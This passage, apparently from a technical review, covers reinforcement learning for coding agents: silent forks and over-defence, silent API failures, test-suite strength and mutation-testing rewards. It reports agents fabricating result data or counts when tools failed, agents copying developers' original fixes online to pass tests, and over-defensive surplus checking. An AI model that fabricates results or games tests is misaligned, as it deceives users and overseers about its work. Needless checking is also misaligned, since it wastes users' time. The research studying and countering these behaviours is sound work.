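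| The settings file exists but is damaged | Use the same defaults without a message | Error masking, because the user's choices silently disappear |
| `split` receives a `k` of zero | Return an empty list | Error masking, because the specification requires an error |

Masking can also disable the code meant to detect errors. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes an agent system in daily use whose audit ran a list of checks and counted those with the status "fail". Checks that crashed had the status "error", so the summary left them out and reported that every rule held. Another 67 checks had their code in the wrong field of a settings file. For months the system ran an empty program for each and recorded a pass. The problem was discovered only when a new check missed a deliberate fault.

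### Surplus tests and silent forks

An agent can also take too many precautions without adding any code. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Defense in Coding Agents Begins at Silent Forks*, define over-defence as defensive actions beyond what a task requires. Examples are rerunning a test that has just passed, running tests outside the requested scope and adding checks that nobody asked for. (Several of the researchers also worked on *ParanoiaEval*.)

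A silent fork is a point in a run where the agent can choose a proportionate or a disproportionate action, and every available action leads to the same outcome. For instance, once the requested test has passed, the agent can submit its work or run the test again, and the work is correct either way. The researchers found 317 forks where over-defence began in successful runs by Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model. At 316 of them, neither option changed the repository. The study is therefore mostly about unnecessary testing and provides only indirect evidence about unnecessary code or error masking.

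Outcome rewards give no useful signal at such a fork. Let $\pi(a)$ be the probability that the model takes action $a$, and $Q$ the expected reward, which is the same for every action. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model's parameters along the gradient of the expected reward, written $\nabla$. Because the probabilities always sum to 1, the fork's contribution is

$$\sum_a Q\,\nabla\pi(a) = Q\,\nabla\sum_a \pi(a) = Q\,\nabla 1 = 0$$

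On average, training pushes the model towards neither action. The same reasoning applies to code that no test exercises, such as a needless null check, but not to `get_price` in the test with the unreachable database, where the default turns a fail into a pass.

One remedy is to reward a run only if it succeeds and contains no disproportionate action. Luo and colleagues wrote a rule-based checker to detect these actions and added it to the reward. But a run may pass several silent forks and earns the reward only if the model acts proportionately at all of them. If it does so with probability $p_i$ at fork $i$, the probability for the whole run is $\rho = p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_m$. A group of $G$ successful attempts contains a difference in reward with probability

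$$1 - (1-\rho)^G - \rho^G$$

If an attempt is rewarded only when it gets every fork right, and has even odds at each, the chance that eight attempts receive differing rewards is 99% with one fork but only 12% with six. In the actual GRPO training, 71% of groups on tasks that did not state how much checking to do received identical rewards. After 12 rounds, the model wrote excessive defensive code about as often as before.

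Luo and colleagues' own method, ForkDPO, uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. The checker replays a successful run and finds the fork, where the model first took a surplus action. The model then generates several alternatives from that point, and the first that does exactly what the task requires becomes the preferred action. A second set of pairs trains the model not to do too little. In these pairs, a required check is preferred to submitting too early.

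The researchers trained on tasks from 30 repositories and tested on 48 tasks from four others. The results for tasks with no stated amount of checking were as follows:

| Method | Over-defensive runs, before | After | Median time per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO with the checker in the reward | 59.4% | 64.6% | 123 to 117 seconds |
| DPO on pairs from random points | 70.3% | 67.7% | 143 to 128 seconds |
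| ForkDPO | 70.3% | 58.9% | 143 to 90 seconds |

ForkDPO achieved a reduction of 11.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 19.8). GRPO started from a lower figure, so comparing the changes is more informative than comparing the final levels. ForkDPO's updates took under an hour, compared with 9.5 hours for GRPO.

The improvement came mainly from tasks that asked the agent only to run a Python test. On Python tasks that required an edit and a check, the rate was 21.2% before training and 23.1% after. The model ran a full test suite without being asked in 53.6% of runs before training and 52.6% after. Counting every unrequested full test run as excess is debatable when the agent has edited code, because Wang, Pradel and Liu found patches that were counted as passing but failed other tests in the same project.

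An earlier round of training shows how discouraging surplus actions could lead a model to neglect required ones. When the researchers used only the pairs that discouraged surplus actions, the model submitted without a required check in up to 11.9% of runs on one set of tasks. On tasks like those in training, its completion rate fell from 99% to 70%. Adding the pairs that favoured required checks removed both problems.

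### Silent failures in an agent's tools

When `get_price` returns 0, it hides a failure from the rest of the program, and an agent's tools can hide failures from the agent in the same way. An agent often gets data through an API, an interface that lets one program request data or services from another. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) tested 15 public research APIs with requests that contained plausible mistakes, such as a misnamed filter. Eleven answered at least one faulty request without reporting an error. Some ignored the filter and returned the count for the whole collection, which in one case was 691 times too large.

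In the main experiment, agents had to count how many of 400 catalogue records met two or three conditions. Six types of injected fault made the API return a plausible answer with a success code, and repeating the request returned the same answer. Without any safeguard, the three GPT-5.6 models gave a wrong count in 59.0%, 62.3% and 89.4% of the faulted runs, and seven open models averaged 74.0%. The 89.4% was for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also the most accurate of the three when the API worked, at 98.6%.

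The agents could have detected these faults only by running extra queries, not by reading the response more carefully. The number of records that meet conditions A and B, plus the number that meet A but not B, should equal the number that meet A. If 120 records meet A and the API ignores the second condition, the queries for the first two counts both return 120, and their sum is 240 instead of 120.

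Dip and colleagues had the software that runs the agent's tool calls perform this check. When the software warned the open models that a count had failed, they still gave a wrong count in 70.1% of faulted runs. When the prompt also allowed the answer that the count could not be determined, the figure fell to 18.2%, though it varied from 0% to 59% between models. With the warning alone, GPT-5.6 Sol was wrong in 11.3% of its faulted runs, but the other two GPT-5.6 models were wrong in more than half of theirs. Withholding the suspect count worked best, leaving 1.7% of answers wrong for the open models and at most 1.4% for each GPT-5.6 model.

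Withholding an answer prevents errors but rarely leads to a correct count. Among the open models, the share of correct answers under faults fell from 16.4% to 2.4%, because the agents nearly always reported that they could not determine the count. The safeguard also misses faults that leave the arithmetic consistent. The GPT-5.6 runs were added after the planned experiments, and company policy prevents the release of the logs.

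Agents were more cautious in *SilentProbe* (2026), which examined APIs in commercial and public use. When a search wrongly returned nothing, most of their answers included some warning of uncertainty. But in 41% of silent failures, agents falsely reported that nothing matched, and in 12% they invented a figure. In 94 such cases, agents tried a different search term only 11 times, and none found the missing data.

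### The same error, delivered differently

A clear error message doesn't always stop an agent from making things up either. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) studied how an agent's next action depends on where the error message appears in the conversation. Normally the message appears only in the tool's output. The paper's software can add a new user turn that repeats the error and advises the model to retry, correct the request, or stop and tell the user.

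One test of this used a coding agent that had to download data, write a result file and test it. In one condition, the data service refused access, so any result file had to contain made-up data. Two models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, each attempted six tasks. Without the note, Qwen3-8B wrote such a file in two of its six runs and Qwen3-32B in three. With the note, the agent reported the access problem in all 12 runs and never wrote a file.

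Twelve runs per condition are too few to estimate the effect reliably. The note also included an instruction to report the problem, so position was not the only difference. When the service failed only temporarily, the larger model passed all six tasks with the note and three without it, while the smaller model passed two with the note and three without it.

Woo and colleagues also ran larger experiments that kept the note's wording the same and varied its position. When an error could not be fixed, Llama-3.3-70B correctly stopped in 95% of cases with the original message. If the software deleted the failed request and put the note in an earlier turn, the model stopped in only 2% of cases. If the software kept the failed request and put the note in a new turn, the model always stopped. Most other models showed little difference between the two placements. In a test on real coding sessions,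 one larger model acted correctly 57.8% of the time when the failed request was kept and 45.6% when it was deleted, but the data came from only six sessions.

These experiments changed the input to models that were already trained, but training could also reward an agent more for reporting failure than for guessing wrong. Under a pass-or-fail reward, an agent that reports a refused connection gets nothing, while one that invents a result file may pass if the tests check only the file's format. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) ranks success above an explicit fallback, and a fallback above an error. Models learned to use the fallback selectively in navigation, mathematics and the game Minesweeper, where they also succeeded more often and made fewer errors. Applying this ranking to code would require tests that can distinguish an honest fallback from a plausible default.

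## Training experiments with stronger tests

If training with weak tests makes a model careless, copies trained on the same tasks with stronger tests should write more complete programs for new tasks. Rajan's 2026 audit of two task collections found that the tests for about a quarter of the tasks accept at least one wrong solution. Rajan called comparing the copies the natural next step.

### One model, two test suites

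*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* reports the most careful experiment of this kind. The researcher trained copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, on 250 short Python problems from MBPP. Some copies earned reward for passing the original MBPP tests, about 3 per task, and others only for passing the extra tests from EvalPlus, about 105 per task. Each copy trained with GRPO for 400 steps in groups of eight attempts, and the comparison was repeated with five random seeds. The researcher preregistered the study, fixing the main question and the size of a meaningful difference before collecting the data.

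After training, the models were scored with the extra tests on 292 unseen tasks from MBPP and HumanEval. The models trained on the extra tests passed only 0.20 percentage points more often than the other models (90% confidence interval −0.42 to 0.74). The data rule out a loss of 1.5 points, the threshold set in the plan. The scoring should have favoured the models trained on the extra tests, because their reward used the same kind of test.

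However, training had a small effect. Both groups of models improved by 2 to 3 points on unseen MBPP tasks and by less than 2 on HumanEval, which left little room for the choice of tests to matter. A loss of 1.5 points would have erased most of the gain, and the data don't rule out a loss of about a third of it.

Rewarding the extra tests made little difference even on the training tasks. Over all of training, the models rewarded for the extra tests passed those tests in 50.4% of attempts. The models rewarded for the original tests passed both suites, a slightly stricter standard, in 50.0% of attempts.

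### What the weak tests rewarded

The training rewards differed far more than the models' performance did. The share of attempts rewarded was 8.37 percentage points higher with the original tests, so a developer who watched only the training reward would have thought the models trained with those tests were much better. About 15% of the attempts rewarded under the original tests (2,821) were apparent false positives because they failed the extra tests.

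Some of these were correct programs that faulty extra tests had rejected. The researcher classified all 2,821 under written rules and found that 47.6% were truly wrong (95% confidence interval 36.4% to 60.5%). In other cases, the extra tests used inputs the task did not allow, required an arbitrary convention or hit a time limit. The share of truly wrong programs was 68.8% under the first version of the rules and fell as the researcher identified more faulty tests. Repeating the experiment with two other small models gave shares of 45.4% and 62.8%.

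A check that took little compute predicted, before training, which tasks would be most likely to reward wrong programs. The researcher sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and, among those that passed the original tests, recorded the share that failed the extra ones. Across tasks, this share had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of rewarded attempts that were false positives during training. On the 77 tasks where the check found a weakness, 45.9% of rewarded attempts were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the others.

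Training does not seem to have taught the models these errors. False positives made up 14.5% of rewarded attempts in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a difference well within the noise. The researcher also sampled programs from the three untrained models on 11 tasks with persistent errors and kept those that passed only the original tests. On 9 of the 11 tasks, the characteristic wrong output was at least as common among these programs as after training. On the task with the most persistent errors, all 55 truly wrong programs were different, so the model had not converged on one trick.

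This comes close to the before-and-after comparison that could separate incentives from inheritance as explanations. The steady share of false positives fits inheritance better, but the measurement is imperfect because about half of the apparent false positives were not actually wrong.

GRPO could have reinforced the errors, because in 11.9% of the groups with at least one passing attempt, every passing attempt was a false positive, so those programs received all the positive advantage. Any effect was too small to detect in 400 steps. The researcher then trained the two other models for 800 steps with three seeds each, and again the share of such groups did not grow. That result is solid for one model, but the experiment would probably have missed a rise of about four percentage points in the other.

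The only hint that training without the extra tests did harm came from the 47 unseen MBPP tasks with weak original tests, where the main model scored 1.6 points higher if it had trained on the extra tests. One of the other models scored 1.4 points lower with them, so the difference may be due to chance. All three models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and wrote short functions, so the results provide little evidence about a large agent working on a whole repository.

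### Larger models and harder problems

Other studies, mostly of larger models and programming contest problems, have found that test quality matters. In *AceReason-Nemotron*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained reasoning models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. For the coding stage, they chose 8,520 contest problems whose tests included tricky edge cases and very large inputs. They then ran two ablations, experiments that change one part of a method to measure its effect.

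In one ablation, Chen and colleagues mixed in problems whose tests let wrong solutions pass. Accuracy on the evaluation problems dropped suddenly midway through training. They suspect the model had learned to ignore corner cases or to use brute-force methods too slow for large inputs. In the other ablation, they added problems whose tests they could not verify or whose official solution failed the tests. Accuracy then levelled off early, perhaps because the model had abandoned correct methods that the faulty tests rejected.

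These are the most worrying results, but the design cannot isolate the effect of the tests because the added problems also differed from the original ones in other ways. The paper also shows the outcomes only as curves. A better experiment would use the same added problems in two separate training runs, one with weak tests and one with repaired tests.

*Themis* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that. Its system uses a language model to write a program that generates ordinary, extreme and complex inputs for each contest problem. A second program discards inputs that break the problem's stated limits, and a known correct solution supplies the expected outputs. The system then selects about 20 tests per problem, favouring those that expose errors in deliberately varied wrong solutions.

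Ye and colleagues used stronger tests to train four 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 on problems from TACO, a collection in which about 40% of problems had five tests or fewer. Their headline gain of 3–5% is over the same models before training, so it includes any benefit the original tests would also have given. Compared with copies trained on the original tests, all four models made small gains of 0.8 to 1.8 points, averaged over LiveCodeBench and the extended versions of HumanEval and MBPP. (This range corrects one average in the paper that doesn't match the columns it averages.)

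Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping*, aimed their tests at specific mistakes. Their system, RobustTests, works as follows:

1. A language model writes faulty solutions, and the system keeps those that pass some of the existing tests but not all.
2. The model writes new tests that at least one faulty solution should fail.
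3. A checking program removes invalid inputs, and a reference solution supplies the correct outputs.
4. The system groups tests that catch the same faulty solutions and picks from different groups, so that the final suite covers many kinds of mistake.

The researchers trained Qwen3-32B on about 3,300 contest problems with about 40 tests each, and the comparison models had the same number of tests per problem. With a reward given only when all tests passed, the new suites raised the LiveCodeBench score from 65.4% to 67.8%. Since the number of tests was the same, the gain came from their quality. Just choosing a more varied set of the existing tests raised the score to 66.9%.

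Zhang and colleagues also changed the reward. If $f$ is the fraction of tests that a program passes, the reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} 1.1 & \text{if } f = 1 \\ f/10 & \text{if } 0 < f < 1 \\ -0.1 & \text{if } f = 0 \end{cases}$$

This denser reward added another 0.6 points, for a final score of 68.4%. Suppose that no attempt in a group passes all 40 tests, but half the attempts pass 39 and half pass 20. An all-tests-pass reward gives them all zero, so the model learns nothing from them. With the new reward, GRPO gives the better half an advantage of +1 and the rest −1. The factor of 0.1 has no effect here, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. This may be why Zhang and colleagues found that varying the factor from 0.05 to 0.20 made little difference.

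Partial credit helps a model go from passing 20 tests to passing 39. But if the last test covers a rare case, training can't reward the model for handling that case until one of its attempts does.

Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) mainly studied program speed in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, but they also trained three models on the same 1,000 or so contest problems with and without extra correctness tests. On unseen problems from the same collection, the extra tests raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 43.5% to 46.7%. On LiveCodeBench, another set of unseen problems, they lowered it from 44.2% to 42.6%. The other two models, each with 32 billion parameters, also improved on the first set and got worse on the second.

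### Why the results differ

The four studies that compared test suites on largely the same problems disagree less than their headlines suggest:

| Study | Model size | Evaluation on unseen problems | Change with stronger tests, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* | 1.5 billion | MBPP and HumanEval | +0.2 |
| Ye and colleagues | 7 billion | Average of three benchmarks | +0.8 to +1.8 |
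| Zhang and colleagues, without the denser reward | 32 billion | LiveCodeBench | +2.4 |
| Chambon and colleagues | 7 and 32 billion | Problems from the same collection | +1.6 to +3.2 |
| Chambon and colleagues | 7 and 32 billion | LiveCodeBench | −1.1 to −2.0 |

Some of the variation is probably noise. Chambon and colleagues estimate from repeated training runs that a single run of their 7-billion-parameter model has a 95% margin of error of 1.4 points on their own test problems. A difference between two such runs therefore needs to be about 2 points to be convincing. The margins will differ for other models and benchmarks, but several of the changes in the table are no bigger than 2 points.

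Model size may explain the rest, but the evidence is weak. The studies with larger models also used harder problems and longer training, which makes the effect of size hard to separate. In Chambon and colleagues' study, the smallest model gained 3.2 points from the extra tests, compared with 1.6 and 1.7 for the larger ones.

Task difficulty is a better candidate. On about two-thirds of the MBPP tasks with enough data, the check before training found no weakness in the original tests. Contest problems often depend on extreme inputs and time limits, so a thin test suite can accept many programs that use the wrong method. A model could also learn a brute-force method on one problem and repeat it on others. The 55 different wrong programs on a single MBPP task shared no such shortcut.

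Weak tests can also slow training by accepting nearly everything. Ye and colleagues trained one model on 10,000 randomly chosen problems from KodCode, a synthetic collection with weak tests. Rewards quickly approached 1, and the model's average score fell slightly, from 57.2% to 56.7%. When tests accept 95% of attempts, 81% of groups of four earn identical rewards, and the model learns nothing from them. When tests accept 60%, only 16% of groups do. On MBPP, the original tests accepted about 59% of attempts, so rewards still differed within most groups of eight. When Ye and colleagues removed easy and thinly tested problems from KodCode, the average rose to 57.7%, and generating new tests for the remaining problems raised it to 58.8%.

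Whether a checker repeats the same mistakes also matters. Random mistakes tend to average out over many attempts, and earlier work cited in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* found that training tolerates them at rates of up to 15%. A weak test suite, however, accepts the same wrong program every time. In arithmetic experiments the paper also cites, systematic false positives caused anything from a plateau to a collapse, depending on which wrong answers the checker accepted rather than how many. But the errors on MBPP were also persistent and did little damage, so persistence alone cannot explain how harmful errors are.

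An evaluation can detect an improvement only if its tests measure it. Chambon and colleagues found gains on problems from their own collection, which they scored with the same kinds of tests they had added to training. LiveCodeBench has about 35 tests per problem, most of them small and fast, so a program may get no credit for handling a harder case. This could explain why scores there did not rise, but not why they fell. The drop may be noise, or the model may have adapted to one style of problem.

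All of these evaluations use short functions or contest problems, where the input is normally guaranteed to be valid and system failures such as a full disk do not occur. They measure correctness on unusual but valid inputs, so even the positive results are not evidence about error paths.

### Tests that punish correct code

Adding tests also adds chances to reject a correct program. Zhang and colleagues generated about 200 tests per problem, and their checking program rejected about 30% as invalid. When they inspected the accepted tests by hand, about 10% were still invalid.

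Under the all-tests-pass reward, leaving out the checking program lowered the LiveCodeBench score from 67.8% to 66.0%, which removed three-quarters of the gain from the better tests. Under the denser reward, which gives partial credit, the score fell less, from 68.4% to 67.2%. A correct program that fails one bad test out of 40 gets no reward under the all-tests-pass rule, but with partial credit it still scores above most wrong programs.

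If the remaining invalid tests were spread randomly across problems and each rejected correct code, only about 1.5% of problems ($0.9^{40}$) would have 40 valid tests, and correct programs would almost never earn full reward. Since the training worked, the invalid tests were probably concentrated in a few problems or often accepted correct code.

Chambon and colleagues had a language model write 10 input-generating programs for each contest problem, and took 15 candidate tests from each program. They kept only the tests on which the outputs of human solutions agreed. They also removed tests that caused too many crashes or timeouts, solutions that the new tests contradicted, and problems with few correct solutions or many false positives. This left 2,723 of the 12,275 problems.

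A strict agreement rule protects correct code, but it can also remove useful tests. If half of the supposedly correct solutions share a bug on some rare input, their output will differ from the others', and the rule will discard the test that exposes the bug.

Checking whether inputs are valid carries a similar risk. The specification of `split` requires an error when `k` is below 1. A language model writing a validity check for `split` might treat "`k` must be at least 1" as a limit on the input and discard every test with `k = 0`. The suite would then be larger and free of invalid inputs, but it would never test the missing error check. This is rarely an issue in contest problems, where inputs are guaranteed to stay within the stated limits, but specifications for ordinary software often define what the code should do when an input breaks a limit.

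Repository tasks rarely come with a pool of correct solutions to compare. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a filter for tasks built from real GitHub changes. Each task's tests already had to fail on the old code and pass on the programmers' fix, but some task descriptions were only a few words long or referred to private Slack discussions. Some tests checked a feature unrelated to the description or required the output to include the programmers' spelling mistakes.

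The filter is an AI agent that explores the repository, runs commands and reads the tests. It judges whether the description is clear enough to work from and whether the tests match it. Measured against human labels, the version that also saw the programmers' fix had F1 scores (which combine missed cases and false alarms) of 91 out of 100 on clarity and 81 on the match. Judging the match is harder because the agent has to work out what the tests check.

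Bad tasks were much more common among those the model never solved than among those it often solved. A rule like SWE-Master's, which discards issues that trial attempts never solve, will therefore remove many bad tasks, but also sound tasks that are hard.

The Qwen team trained an internal model with and without the filter. Filtering improved results on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro but made little difference on SWE-bench Verified. As in the *AceReason-Nemotron* ablations, the paper shows only training curves for this comparison, and the filter changed both the tasks the model trained on and the quality of their tests.

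### Qualities that the tests did not measure

The MBPP experiment found no sign that training made untested behaviour worse. Two results from larger models suggest that it can, although neither concerns rare cases.

Chambon and colleagues measured the correctness and speed of programs written by Qwen2.5-32B at two points in a training run that rewarded only correctness. After 1,000 steps, 49.2% of its programs were correct, and 22.2% were both correct and in the faster half when ranked against human solutions. After 10,000 steps, the figures were 54.8% and 21.1%, so the share of correct programs that were fast fell from 45% to 39%. In a run that required both correctness and speed, that share rose from 51% to 71%, and slightly more programs were correct at the end.

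The incentive explanation predicts a fall in an unrewarded quality such as speed. But speed may instead have fallen because the newly solved problems were harder to solve with fast programs. Fast programs were also in the minority at the start, so the sampling drift described in *F-GRPO* could have made them rarer.

Adding a new measure to the reward can make programs less likely to be correct if wrong programs can also earn credit for it. When Chambon and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B credit for speed even if a program was wrong, 35.8% of its programs were correct, compared with 46.2% when only correct programs could earn reward. When they rewarded speed alone, the share of correct programs fell to zero. A reward for defensive code could fail in the same way if it did not also require correct results.

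The other result is about how agents reach a passing patch. The Qwen team found that some agents looked up the programmers' original fix online. This happened in only 4.3% of the training attempts it reviewed, but 72.3% of those passed, compared with 60.0% overall. The team then trained a model with a monitor that penalized this and other shortcuts, and compared it with a model trained without one. Averaged over three versions of SWE-bench, the results were:

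| Training | Passed without a detected shortcut | Passed with a detected shortcut | All passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the monitor | 40.2% | 28.6% | 68.8% |
| With the monitor | 60.5% | 0.6% | 61.1% |

Without the monitor, the share of honest passes fell sharply late in training while the overall pass rate stayed high. So training made the problem worse here, whereas on MBPP it seems only to have preserved existing errors. The comparison somewhat favours the monitored model, because the team trained that model to avoid the same patterns they later counted, and the monitor may have missed other shortcuts.

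Stronger tests would not have solved this problem, because a copy of the programmers' fix handles the same rare cases as the original and passes any test the original passes.

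## Mutation testing as a training signal

In several of these experiments, better tests produced slightly better models. But developers need a way to tell which tests are better. Coverage is a poor guide, and mutation testing offers a stricter measure.

### Planting faults in `split`

The procedure starts with a program that passes its test suite. A tool copies the program, makes one small change to the copy, such as replacing `<` with `<=`, and runs the suite on it. The altered copy is a mutant. If at least one test fails, the suite has killed the mutant. If every test passes, the mutant survives. The tool repeats this with many different changes and computes

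$$\text{mutation score} = \frac{\text{mutants killed}}{\text{all mutants}}$$

Here are five mutants of the complete `split`, tested with the original inputs (100, 4), (90, 3) and (10, 1):

| Change to `split` | Result with the three tests | What kills it |
|---|---|---|
| The `+` that joins the two lists becomes `-` | Killed | Any valid input, because Python can't subtract lists |
| `k < 1` becomes `k <= 1` | Killed | (10, 1) |
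| `share + 1` becomes `share + 0` | Survives | (10, 3) |
| `k - left` becomes `k + left` | Survives | (10, 3) |
| The check on `k` disappears | Survives | A `k` of −2, which must raise an error |

The suite kills two of the five mutants, a score of 40%. The third mutant drops the leftover cents, just as the incomplete `split` does. It survives because every total in the suite divides evenly, so the suite is missing a test with a remainder. Adding (10, 3), with expected shares of 4, 3 and 3, kills this mutant and the next one and raises the score to 80%. Adding a test with a negative `k` raises it to 100%.

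Coverage reveals nothing about the leftover cents, because the three tests already run the line that hands them out. *RM-RF* (Bruches, Grebenkin and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case at Meta, where a system writes tests to kill mutants. Engineers accepted more than 70% of its tests, and many of those raised the mutation score substantially without adding any line coverage.

### A grade for the tests, not the program

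A high mutation score doesn't mean that the program is correct. The incomplete version, `[total // k] * k`, has no check on `k`, so a mutation tool has nothing to alter there, and no surviving mutant will reveal that the check is missing.

Whether mutation testing exposes the bug with leftover cents depends on where the tester gets the expected answer. If the tool replaces `//` with `/`, which divides without rounding, the mutant passes all three tests because Python treats 25.0 and 25 as equal. To kill it, the tester might again try (10, 3). The new test exposes the bug if the tester takes the expected answer from the specification. But if the tester copies the program's own output of 3, 3, 3, the test kills the mutant and will fail if someone later fixes the bug.

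A mutation score can therefore help a coding agent only by improving the tests. Developers can then use those tests to choose among several programs an agent has written, or to reward the agent during training. Much of the research covers only the first step, training a model to write better tests.

### Equivalent mutants and real faults

Some mutants, called equivalent mutants, behave exactly like the original. For whole numbers, `k <= 0` means the same as `k < 1`, so no valid test can distinguish two versions of `split` that differ only in which condition they use. No algorithm can identify all equivalent mutants. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (Kiele, Saad and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that 5–20% of the mutants that tools generate are equivalent, so a perfect test suite may score well below 100%.

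Other mutants can be killed but aren't worth killing. If a tool changes the wording of the error message in `split`, only a test that requires the exact wording will fail. That test would also reject correct programs that word the message differently.

The larger question is whether test suites that kill small artificial faults also catch real ones. DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward argued in 1978 that they usually do, because competent programmers write programs that are nearly right, and because tests that detect simple faults tend to detect complicated ones too. The best-known evidence for this is *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just et al., 2014), which examined 357 real faults in five open-source Java programs. For 73% of them, the tests that exposed the fault also killed mutants that the rest of the suite had missed. Suites that killed more mutants also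 caught more real faults, even when coverage was the same.

Papadakis and colleagues challenged this in 2018. Larger suites kill more mutants and catch more real faults, so the two measures rise together even if neither predicts the other. When the researchers compared suites of equal size on large C and Java programs, the correlation between the two measures was weak. The suites with the highest mutation scores still caught significantly more real faults than random suites of the same size. Mutation testing therefore seems to be a good way to choose which test to add next, but a poor way to estimate how many real faults a suite will catch.

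Neither result settles the question for neglected rare cases. Most mutation rules alter existing code, while the typical fault in an agent's program may be a check the agent never wrote. The rule in the last row of the table comes closest to producing this fault because it deletes a check, but a tool can apply it only to a program that has the check.

### Reward for killing new mutants

*MIST-RL* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses mutants to compute the reward for a model that writes tests. The training starts from CodeRM-8B, which was already trained for this task, and continues with GRPO in groups of eight. The model reads a problem and a solution and writes a series of tests. A tool makes mutants of a correct solution by changing its arithmetic, comparisons, logic, assignments, constants and signs.

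A test earns credit only for mutants that no earlier test in the series has killed. If $\Delta_t$ is the weighted number of new kills by test $t$, the reward for a test that passes on the correct solution is

$$r_t = \begin{cases} \alpha R_{\text{qual}} + \beta \Delta_t & \text{if } \Delta_t > 0 \\ -0.5\, e^{t/10} & \text{if } \Delta_t = 0 \end{cases}$$

$R_{\text{qual}}$ is a small bonus for precise checks, such as requiring an exact value or a particular error. $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fixed weights. The penalty for a redundant test grows from about 0.55 for the first test to 1.36 for the tenth, which discourages long suites.

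Of the five mutants of `split`, the test (100, 4) kills the one that subtracts lists and earns credit for it. The second test, (90, 3), kills only the same mutant and loses 0.61. The third, (10, 1), earns credit for killing the `k <= 1` mutant, and adding (10, 3) earns credit for two more mutants. A model trained this way should learn to stop writing tests like (90, 3) and to look for inputs like (10, 3).

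On the extended version of HumanEval, the trained model killed 74.0% of mutants with 6.1 tests per problem, while CodeRM-8B killed 45.5% with 7.6. Its lead in mutation score was smaller on two other benchmarks, about 9 points on each. Qwen3-14B, a larger general model with no such training, killed 58.7% on HumanEval with only 5.1 tests.

Both parts of the reward mattered. When the researchers gave credit for mutants that earlier tests had killed, the score fell to 65.1%. When they removed the penalty for redundant tests, the score stayed high but the average suite grew to 14.2 tests.

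In one problem, the program must determine whether rotating a list can sort it. A mutant skipped the first rotation that the program should try. CodeRM-8B's tests used longer lists that didn't need that rotation, so the mutant passed them. The trained model wrote a test with the list `[2, 1]`, which needs it.

The training aimed for a high mutation score, so a more independent check is whether the tests help choose correct code. Zhu and colleagues had another model write 10 programs for each HumanEval problem and picked the program that passed the most generated suites. With the new tests, the chosen program was correct on 48.8% of problems, compared with 45.7% for CodeRM-8B's tests, a gain of 3.05 points, or five of HumanEval's 164 problems. With 20 programs to choose from, the gain was 1.2 points, or two problems. A perfect choice would have reached 70.1% with 10 programs and 75.0% with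 20.

A large gain in mutation score therefore led to a small gain in choosing code. Zhu and colleagues did not train a coding model with these tests.

The amount of computation is another obstacle, because a tool may have to run every test on every mutant. Zhu and colleagues reduce it by skipping mutants that earlier tests have killed. Bruches and colleagues trained a model to predict, without running anything, whether a new test will run successfully, add coverage or kill more mutants. Its average F1 score over the three predictions was 0.69, so a model trained to write tests with these predictions as its reward would often receive the wrong reward.

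### Mutants aimed at the gaps

Mutants made by fixed rules are often too easy to kill, so Kiele and colleagues asked language models to write them instead. Each model received a problem from HumanEval or MBPP, a correct solution and the original tests, and had to add one subtle fault that those tests would miss. The extended tests from EvalPlus then checked whether the fault was real.

Gemini 3.1 Pro produced a successful mutant for 87.8% of HumanEval problems and 79.1% of MBPP problems, with a single attempt at each. When the prompt left out the tests, those rates fell to 12.2% and 23.0%. Of the mutants made by mutmut, a standard rule-based tool, only 4.4% succeeded on HumanEval and 5.7% on MBPP. The comparison somewhat favors Gemini, because mutmut makes many mutants per problem. On HumanEval, mutmut produced 126 successful mutants, not far behind Gemini's 144, but it took 2,841 attempts.

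Feedback can replace much of what a model learns from seeing the tests. Without the tests in the prompt, Gemini's success rate rose from 12.2% to 83.5% when it had up to three attempts and was told which test had caught its mutant.

Another 65 of Gemini's mutants passed even the extended tests. One of the researchers inspected them and judged 9 to be equivalent to the original, 7 to depend on an unclear specification, and 49 to be real faults that EvalPlus had missed. For example, one HumanEval problem is to count how often a piece of text occurs in a longer one, and no test covers the case where the shorter text is empty. Even the suites used as the stronger reward in the MBPP experiment therefore miss some rare cases.

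The study prompted models but did not train them on the mutants. Its method resembles the way Yu, Li and their respective colleagues used altered fixes to strengthen SWE-bench. Such mutants could replace the fixed rules in a reward like MIST-RL's, but the reward would need a way to recognize equivalent mutants in projects without extended tests.

### Reward for reaching rare branches

Coverage is a cheaper signal than mutation. Shi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *CVeDRL*, trained a very small model, with 0.6 billion parameters, to write tests that reach more branches of a correct program. With a reward proportional to coverage, the model kept testing ordinary inputs and missed many boundary conditions. The researchers therefore changed the reward for a coverage of $c$ to

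$$\frac{e^{\alpha c} - 1}{e^{\alpha} - 1}$$

This formula puts more of the reward near full coverage. With $\alpha = 3$, for example, 50% coverage earns 0.18 and 90% earns 0.73, so the last tenth of the branches is worth 0.27 instead of 0.10. Adding this change to the rest of the method raised branch coverage from 92.1% to 97.4% on the extended MBPP, and the share of valid tests from 80.0% to 83.7%.

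When the researchers used the tests to choose among programs, the small model beat CodeRM-8B in all 12 comparisons, but by only 0.01 to 1.75 points. The result shows a gain in efficiency, since the small model is less than a tenth of CodeRM-8B's size, but it is weaker evidence that reaching rare branches helps detect wrong programs.

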